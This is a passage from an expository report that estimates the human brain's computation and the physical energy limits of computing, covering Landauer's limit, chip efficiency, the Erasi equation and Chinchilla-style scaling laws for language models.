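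The table assumes that a synapse requires no computation while it is idle. If a faithful model had to update every synapse each millisecond, the total would be at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. But the brain may use many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity that a computer could store as a single number. Carlsmith cites a suggestion that the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways, which would allow a much smaller total.

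No one can yet build a working copy of a human brain to find out how much computation it performs. Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. They did not know enough about what the neurons do, and this seemed to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

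### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Another approach starts with a part of the brain whose work a program can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that each fibre reports edges and movement in one small patch of the view. In his experience with robot vision, detecting these took about 100 calculations, and he supposed that the retina does it ten times a second:

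10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Scaling up from an estimate of 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina gives different totals for the whole brain depending on the measure used. The brain is very roughly 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, so scaling by mass gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second. It has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, which gives 10¹² to 10¹³, and perhaps a million times as many synapses, which gives 10¹⁵.

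Moravec also left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. More recent neural networks predict the signals that retinal cells send, and they require far more computation. Carlsmith's rough calculations based on these networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. He treats this as weak evidence for a high figure, because researchers had not established that the networks needed to be so large.

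The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is harder to base an estimate on. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person takes roughly 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The whole brain would need 10¹² FLOP/s if 1% of it did equivalent work, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if only 0.001% did. Nobody knows the right percentage, partly because the visual cortex does much more than classify pictures. In mice, activity there also reflects the animal's own movements. Carlsmith concludes only that the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range is probably not much too low.

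### Bounds from energy and communication

The brain's energy supply limits how much it can compute. By the Landauer limit, erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 10²² erasures per second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP's worth of useful work, then 10²² FLOP/s would be enough to match it.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, accepts the limit on erasures as a first-pass calculation. He says a rigorous version would take a large research project, because the standard formula describes much simpler systems than a brain. He also expects the method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre and so probably spends far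 more energy than the physical minimum. Still, he thinks anyone who believes the brain's computation requires much more than 10²² FLOP/s has to answer this argument.

Computers must move information to where it is needed, so communication offers another way to estimate the brain's computation. The research group AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a machine can follow links from one point in a network to another. The few computers it examined performed 1.7 billion traversed edges per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, they correspond to between 10¹⁶ and about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no obvious reason to expect that they do, and Carlsmith did not check the estimate in detail.

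### Higher estimates

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2015) estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Much of the difference between this and lower estimates comes from the large amount of computation he attributed to dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can process signals before passing them on. Dettmers concluded that machines were unlikely to overtake human intelligence this century.

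Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, answered in 2021 that the calculation multiplies quantities that it should add. It counts every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could combine the signals on each branch and then combine the results. Dettmers also allowed 25 operations for interactions between recent moments, but a program could instead keep a running record of the neuron's state. Byrnes also noted that most synapses are idle at any given time. Together, these changes cut the figure by a factor of about 50,000, to within Carlsmith's range. Byrnes was arguing against the 10²¹ figure and gave no estimate of his own.

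A neuron's branches need not add much computation, as an example from Carlsmith illustrates. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one simple formula to the sum, which takes 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs first go to ten branches that each apply their own formula, the neuron can perform more complex computations, but the computation required rises only to 1,120 FLOP. The branches add more if they need updating every millisecond, even when no spikes arrive.

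One experiment also supports a high figure. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith calculates that running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. A much smaller network was enough when the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model, so the complexity seems to come largely from that receptor. They thought a smaller network might also be able to predict the full model. Even if none can, predicting a system can take more computation than the system usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict even though it can't be used to run a supercomputer's calculations.

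### Why copying the brain costs more than matching it

The gap between the computation needed to predict a system and the computation needed to do its job is widest in brain emulation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computation emulation would require at different levels of detail, and Carlsmith reports their figures.

| What the emulation models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
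| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry of metabolism in cells | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Most participants in an informal poll at a workshop on emulation expected the necessary level of detail to lie between modelling neurons' spikes and modelling their metabolism, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in computation. The simple models of mouse neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues assessed in 2025 need less computation. If each human neuron took as much computation as one of those, the brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But researchers have not shown that models this simple are enough for a faithful copy.

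Computer chips are a useful comparison because engineers know exactly what they do. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its logic, and they can switch about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP for every transistor at every tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. Simulating a chip's transistors can also take far more computation than the chip performs. When programmers simulated the transistors of the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, the simulation ran 1,000 times slower than the original chip, on a computer whose clock was about 1,000 times faster.

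Doing what a neuron does may take less computation than simulating the neuron itself. For example, locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and researchers think its electrical processes carry out a few mathematical operations, including a multiplication and a logarithm. A computer could do these operations directly, without calculating the electrical processes.

The most detailed emulations can require more computation than the energy bound of about 10²² FLOP/s because the bound covers only the information that the brain itself processes. A simulation has to calculate how the brain's molecules move, whereas the brain doesn't use any computation to move them. Wolpert similarly says in the Open Philanthropy conversation that the brain carries out some operations directly through its biochemistry, and that these may be hard to simulate in silicon.

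### Comparison with chips and training runs

In 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed a tenth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain. Nvidia's more recent B200 has a peak of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than four times his central estimate, when it uses eight-bit numbers, a precision Carlsmith guesses would be adequate. One B200 would match about 450 brains if the low end of his range is right, but matching a single brain would take about 22 of them if the high end is right.

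Storing one byte for each synapse in a human brain would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes, and a B200 chip has a little under 2 × 10¹¹ bytes of memory. Holding one brain's synapses would therefore take roughly 500 to 5,000 chips, even if a single chip could do the arithmetic. When Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every step.

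Training is a separate cost, and usually a much larger one than running the finished system. The natural comparison is with the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so the central estimate gives

10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same figure. Counting only 20 years would reduce it by a third. Uncertainty about the brain's computation rate matters far more, since Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP for a lifetime of learning.

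AI developers seldom publish their training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is 500 times the central figure for a human lifetime and exceeds the top of the range. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, or 100,000 human lifetimes, but it extrapolated this figure from earlier models in the series well over a year before OpenAI released GPT-6.

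If these estimates are roughly right, the remaining gaps between AI systems and people are not due to training the systems with less computation than a person uses in a lifetime. People may learn more from each operation, or from better data. They also start with what evolution built into the brain, which the 10²⁴ FLOP estimate does not include.

Human learning is also less efficient than learning could be. People spend little of their time on focused study, and Forethought argues that they could learn from much better material. Brains face biological constraints that machines do not. Forethought cites an estimate that removing such handicaps could make training 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than a human lifetime of learning, though it describes its analysis as a rough research note.

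### From brains to machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of dangers from advanced AI, objects to using the brain as a benchmark at all. He argues that a machine with a different design would use computation differently, so figures for the brain are of little use in estimating how much it would need.

Existing systems give some support to Carlsmith's estimate. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, it uses 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Models can pass for human in short conversations, so at least this human ability does not seem to need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. However, an inefficient design could just as easily need far more computation than the brain does.

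The objection is strongest against forecasts that rely on hardware alone. Dettmers recounts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers would reach the power of a brain by 2020 and that the first human-like AI would appear by 2030. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the hardware prediction was right, since ten V100s would have been enough and cost about $100,000. But in 2020 nobody had software that could make those ten chips perform as well as a person.

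Carlsmith replies that brain figures can still show how much computation would be enough. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. If the builders can work out how many bricks would replace the steel, they know that many would be enough, though a better design might need far fewer and they might not know how to build either bridge. In the same way, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can reproduce everything useful that a brain does, the most efficient possible design needs no more than that. Such an estimate sets no lower limit, so even a correct estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s would not prove that machines need that much.

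The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that the brain might set a lower limit too, at least for some tasks. He expects that, for some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, no machine could do those tasks with much less computation than the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

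## The minimum energy of computation

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and present chips use millions of times more than that for each step of arithmetic. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap engineers can close. They also disagree about whether the gap matters, since a machine that replaces a person doesn't have to run on a brain's 20 watts.

### The Landauer limit

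The physicist Rolf Landauer published the argument for a minimum energy of computation in 1961. A box containing a single gas molecule is enough to derive this minimum. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule represents a 0 on the left and a 1 on the right. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. One way is to remove the partition, letting the molecule move through the whole box, and then push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains.

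The molecule keeps bouncing off the piston, so pushing it takes work. At temperature *T*, one molecule in a volume *v* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*v*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Squeezing the volume slowly from *V* to *V*/2 therefore takes

work = ∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v*, from *V*/2 to *V*, = *kT* ln 2

The molecule has as much energy at the end as at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin (27 °C), it amounts to

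1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

This minimum applies to every device that erases a bit. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they absorb at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. Cooling the computer lowers this figure, but a refrigerator on Earth uses at least as much energy to pump out the heat as the cooling saves.

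### What reversible computing would change

The limit applies only when a computer loses information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, so a gate that discards its inputs loses information. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for running a gate that keeps enough information to recover its inputs.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, describe a gate that flips a memory bit if a data bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. Applying the gate a second time undoes the first, so no information is lost. If the memory bit starts as 0, it ends up as a copy of the data, and the gate can release arbitrarily little heat if it works slowly enough. But the copy uses up a blank bit. A machine that reuses its memory must eventually blank that bit again, which releases at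 least the amount of heat set by Landauer's limit. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that energy accounts are misleading if they ignore the energy needed to supply blank memory.

In 1973, Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found a way to avoid most of the energy use from erasing bits. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the final answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the bits holding the intermediate results to blank without erasing them. This takes extra time and memory, but only the answer uses up blank bits.

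The Landauer limit is therefore a principled limit on erasing information. As a limit on computation, it is method-relative, because it applies only to machines that erase information as they compute, as nearly all existing computers do.

### From bits to FLOP per joule

At room temperature the limit allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. To express this in arithmetic operations, Forethought estimates how many bits each operation erases. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and produces one, so it loses 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10. With its slightly lower figure of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, the limit becomes

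3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Forethought estimated that chips in March 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so at its peak speed on 8-bit numbers it performs 4.5 × 10¹² operations per joule. It comes close to Forethought's figure only with 4-bit numbers, which it can process twice as fast.

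### Why practical floors are higher

A memory bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or random thermal motion will flip it. The chance of a flip is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier. If the barrier is only *kT* ln 2, the Landauer limit, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. A chip with 10¹⁰ transistors that switch 10⁹ times a second makes about 10²⁴ switches a day. To keep errors to about one a day, each switch needs a barrier of about 55*kT*, which is 80 times the Landauer limit. Conventional transistors turn all of this energy into heat every time they switch.

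Moving data takes even more energy. A wire on a chip stores electric charge, which the chip has to supply or drain whenever the signal changes. The energy this takes is proportional to the length of the wire and to the square of the voltage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical figures for modern chips, most of which use CMOS circuits.

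| Operation | Joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Switching a transistor reliably, in an ideal conventional chip | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switching a logic gate today | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ |
| One FLOP on 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Reading one bit from the main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules (5 × 10⁻¹² per bit), about 500 times as much as doing arithmetic with it. AI chips can therefore be efficient only if they use each number many times after fetching it. Even then, arithmetic accounts for a small part of the energy they use. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip when Ho and colleagues wrote, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation at its peak speed, nearly five times the energy needed for the arithmetic itself.

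### How much conventional chips can improve

Ho and colleagues estimated the most efficient chip that engineers could build without abandoning present designs. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers and added up two costs:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

For each quantity, the researchers chose a range between what is physically conceivable and what seems realistic. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time, so they set the minimum at 30 switches per operation. Their maximum is 3,000, because real chips also need circuits for control. Their lowest estimate for average wire length is 12.5 nanometres, compared with around 240 on the H100. Voltage can fall from about 0.7 volts today to 0.1 at the lowest. The theoretical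 minimum is 0.036 volts, but they expect that correcting the errors at that voltage would cancel the energy savings.

They then drew random values from these ranges many times, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times as much work, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, giving a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold for the remaining improvement over the H100.

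Forethought still used this estimate in 2025. Chips have since moved closer to the limit. By the same conversion, a B200 could improve about 130-fold before reaching the central figure. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of graphics chips doubled about every 2.7 years over the preceding 15 years. At that pace, a 130-fold improvement would take 19 years, but the pace may not hold so close to the limit.

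The estimate assumes digital chips that represent information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of every switch as heat. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits, light-based connections and devices that compute inside the memory. Any of these might beat the estimated limit, but engineers would first have to make them work in mass-produced chips.

### Is the brain close to the limit?

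Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and its hardware, argues that the brain operates close to the practical limits for a machine of its size and temperature. If he is right, engineers who match the brain's efficiency will have little room to improve on it. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) calls his claims radical.

His calculation begins with wires. He treats a wire as a chain of segments, each about a nanometre long, and supposes that a signal has to pay for a reliable bit, about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, at every segment. The brain has roughly 10¹⁸ nanometres of fibres, which he takes to carry about 10 bits per second:

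10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

Cannell compares synapses to analog multipliers. An analog device represents a number by a quantity of charge, so random noise limits its precision, and he calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ per second, synaptic operations add between 0.1 and 1 watt to his estimate. The total is within about an order of magnitude of the brain's actual power use.

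A smaller brain would have shorter wires but less surface through which to lose heat. If the brain were a tenth as wide and used the same power, each square centimetre of its surface would have to lose 100 times as much heat. Cannell also uses energy to explain why neurons are slow. By his figures, a brain whose neurons worked a million times faster, at the speed of computer chips, would need about 10 megawatts.

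In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a writer using the name DaemonicSigil disputes Cannell's physics. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a device can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat. Multiplication can also be done digitally, and the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way is almost 20,000 times lower than Cannell's analog figure. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

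Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which do lose all the energy of each bit, and that hardly anyone was working on reversible ones. Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, agreed with him that the appeal to reversible computing was unconvincing. But if Cannell's claim covers only conventional computers, it is more about present engineering than thermodynamics, and it cannot rule out future machines that are much more efficient than a brain.

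In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes rejects this treatment of wires even for ordinary electronics. He points out that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at practically the same time. The segments of the wire therefore never hold separate bits, so no bit is copied from one to the next and there is no Landauer cost for each nanometre.

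Byrnes attributes the actual losses to a voltage mismatch. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise on a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Since the energy depends on the square of the voltage, their wires use about 500,000 times more energy than they need to. Tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches could in principle remove the mismatch, and some have worked in laboratories. Byrnes thinks putting them into commercial chips would be very hard but not impossible.

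His formula also gives losses close to those of real chips, so Cannell's formula gains little support from doing the same. David Wolpert's view also counts against Cannell. He expects neurons to be far from the theoretical limits of efficiency, although he did not calculate how far.

The comparison also depends on how much computation the brain is assumed to perform. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain would perform 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 11 times the peak efficiency of a B200. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would perform 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, slightly above Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling for conventional chips, so such chips might never be as efficient as a brain.

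### The electricity cost of a brain-equivalent

An AI system can be less efficient than a brain and still be affordable. An airliner burns far more energy per kilometre than a goose, yet airlines still buy the fuel. Replication depends on whether anyone can supply the power and pay for it.

At Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s draws

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹³ FLOP per joule = 100 watts

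Running at 100 watts for an hour takes 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which costs one cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

But 10¹³ FLOP per joule is a peak figure. If a system achieves 40% of a B200's peak at 8-bit precision, and cooling and other computing equipment double the power needed for each chip, efficiency falls to 0.9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or about 10¹². The energy use and electricity cost of a given computation then rise about tenfold.

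| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | Power at 10¹³ FLOP per joule | Cost per hour | Power at 10¹² FLOP per joule | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 100 watts | 1 cent | 1 kilowatt | 10 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 10 kilowatts | $1 | 100 kilowatts | $10 |
| 10²¹ | 100 megawatts | $10,000 | 1 gigawatt | $100,000 |

Energy would be prohibitive only if the brain's computation were near the highest estimates, and the estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s is hard to reconcile with the Landauer limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can power fewer than 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. A brain performing 10²¹ FLOP/s could therefore erase at most about seven bits per operation, fewer than Forethought assumes for an ideal chip.

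The table leaves out the energy used by a system that spends most of its time fetching data. Suppose a network has 10¹⁴ connections, as many as a low estimate of the brain's synapses, and stores the strength of each in one byte. Reading all the strengths from main memory once takes 8 × 10¹⁴ bits × 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, or 4,000 joules. If the system does this ten times a second, it draws 40 kilowatts and uses $4 of electricity an hour, however efficient its arithmetic is. If 1,000 copies of the system work on different tasks at the same time, one reading can serve all of them, and each copy's share falls to 40 watts. A brain avoids the problem because its synapses both store the connection strengths and apply them.

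Learning also takes energy. Performing the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime would take 10¹² joules at the realistic efficiency, or about 280,000 kilowatt-hours, at a one-off cost of about $28,000.

Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became very cheap, energy would make up most of the cost, and the maximum energy efficiency of chips would limit how cheap computing could get.

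### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a far more pessimistic conclusion. They estimate the power that an artificial superintelligence, a system much more intelligent than people, would need from what they call the Erasi equation:

*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

Here *E*(brain) is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts, and *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs to do the same work. *G* is the number of human brains that the system has to match, and *s* is how far it must surpass them. They set *G* at 8 billion, the whole of humanity, and *s* at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With *f* at 2.7 × 10¹³, the result is

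12 watts × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts

This is more than a trillion times US generating capacity and about 2% of the sun's output. For a system that surpasses only one brain, the equation gives 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times US capacity. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with present computer architectures, though not impossible in principle.

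The energy estimate depends almost entirely on *f*, which Stiefel and Coggan derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, which scales to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain, and one second of activity took more than eight hours to compute. These inputs give an *f* of about 6.5 × 10¹², a quarter of the published value. Their 2023 preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, used an *f* ten times higher and only 8 million brains. Its lowest estimate was 10¹³ watts, about a hundredth of the lowest published figure.

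A factor of four or even a hundred would not make superintelligence feasible under this equation. That conclusion depends on the premise that a machine must perform as much computation as the simulation does. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out", and they rule out clever shortcuts from the start. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But the Blue Brain figure corresponds to the energy needed to simulate the ox's muscles, which a car doesn't have to do.

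The Landauer limit also counts against the premise. The simulation, scaled up to a human brain and run in real time, would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. At the limit, a brain's 12 watts allow at most about 4 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. If the brain performed as much computation as the simulation, it would have to do about 100 operations for every bit it erased, which would make it an extraordinarily good reversible computer. More probably, most of the simulation's arithmetic is the overhead of copying a brain in detail.

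With Carlsmith's central estimate and an efficiency of 10¹² FLOP per joule, *f* falls to about 80. A system three times as capable as one person, in the equation's sense, would then need 3 kilowatts. Matching all of humanity three times over would still take 24 trillion watts, about 20 times US capacity, which would remain out of reach for a long time, but replicating what one person can do doesn't require that.

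### How much room remains in total

Forethought also asks how far AI could progress before it reaches physical limits. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better software. A method that needs half as many operations doubles effective compute.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude remaining |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 (range 9 to 15) |
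| Better chips | About 2 with conventional designs, about 6 at the Landauer limit |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | About 9 more |

Together these come to 23 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth and 32 with all of the sun's. Forethought says it is less confident than usual in this note's methods and conclusions. The note leaves out human constraints, and Forethought expects that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before the physical limits do.

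The estimate for production multiplies the possible growth in AI chips' share of electricity by the possible growth in the total energy supply. Forethought calculated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and supposed that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Both factors are upper limits on what is physically available, not forecasts of what people will build.

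The estimate of six orders of magnitude of improvement for chips is optimistic unless engineers learn to recover the energy of each switch. A chip that loses this energy needs about 80 times the Landauer minimum for each reliable bit, which reduces the possible improvement by nearly two orders of magnitude before counting the energy used in wires. Reversible computing could in principle improve efficiency by more than six orders of magnitude.

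Software accounts for the largest share and has the weakest support. Its range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude combines the five between Forethought's assumed training run for GPT-6 and a human lifetime of learning with 4 to 10 more from improving on human learning. Starting instead from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would lower the range to about 7 to 13. A reduction of 12 orders of magnitude would take the 10²⁹ FLOP assumed for GPT-6 down to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single B200 could perform in less than half a minute at peak speed. No known physical law rules out training a system as capable as GPT-6 that quickly, but nobody has shown that any method could do it.

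## How much accuracy each increase in computation buys

Physics allows far more computation than AI systems use today, but that matters only if more computation makes the systems better. Researchers can measure this most precisely on the task developers first train language models to do, predicting the next token of human text. A model gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* on a token is the natural logarithm of one divided by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and zero if it was 100%. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

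### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the resources spent on training. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later attempt to replicate part of their work, they trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They then fitted the formula

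loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

- *N* is the number of parameters, and *A*/*N*ᵃ is the loss that comes from the model being too small.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the loss that comes from having too little of it.
- *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text.
- *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers estimate from the results.

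Hoffmann and colleagues put *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406, *B* at 411, *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives a loss for Chinchilla of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

The first term is there because people are unpredictable. Suppose that Anna, asked about a borderline deduction, says yes 60% of the time and no 40%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities imitates her perfectly but still has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. A model that gives 90% for yes and 10% for no has an average loss of 0.98. The difference of 0.31 is its excess loss, which is zero for a perfect imitation.

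Nobody has measured *E* directly. Researchers estimate it by extending a fitted curve to infinity, and its value depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimates it at 1.87 for a different collection of web pages. If models of this type could never learn some pattern in human writing, however large they grew, the estimate would include the resulting error along with the text's true unpredictability.

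### The cost of halving the excess loss

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the training compute *C* is roughly 6*ND*. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. At the best split, a small shift in either direction gains as much from one term as it loses from the other, which requires *aA*/*N*ᵃ = *bB*/*D*ᵇ. The two terms then shrink in step as the budget grows, and the excess loss is proportional to

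*C* to the power −*ab*/(*a* + *b*)

With the 2022 values, the excess loss scales as compute to the power −0.154, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. Later estimates put this multiple lower.

| Fit | *a* | *b* | Excess loss removed by ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% | 90 times |
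| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.35 | 0.35 | 33% | 51 times |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.35 | 0.37 | 34% | 49 times |

There are good reasons to prefer the later estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. That is right only if *a* and *b* are equal, but their fitted values differ. The replication found that their fit was inconsistent with their other two methods. According to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), they also rounded their coefficients enough to bias predictions. One weakness of the re-estimate is that the replicators had to transcribe the data from published figures, because DeepMind never released the raw results (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026).

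Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train and had an excess loss of about 0.25. Reducing the excess to 0.06, or about two halvings, would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if each halving requires 90 times as much compute, and 1.5 × 10²⁷ if each requires 50 times as much.

The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when *a* and *b* are nearly equal, the best ratio of text to parameters hardly changes with the budget. The usual figure is 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on much more text, because a smaller model costs less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 1,900 per parameter.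 Models keep learning at such ratios, though *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* found that they learn more slowly than the scaling law predicts. Developers now also use a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning, which the formula does not cover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.
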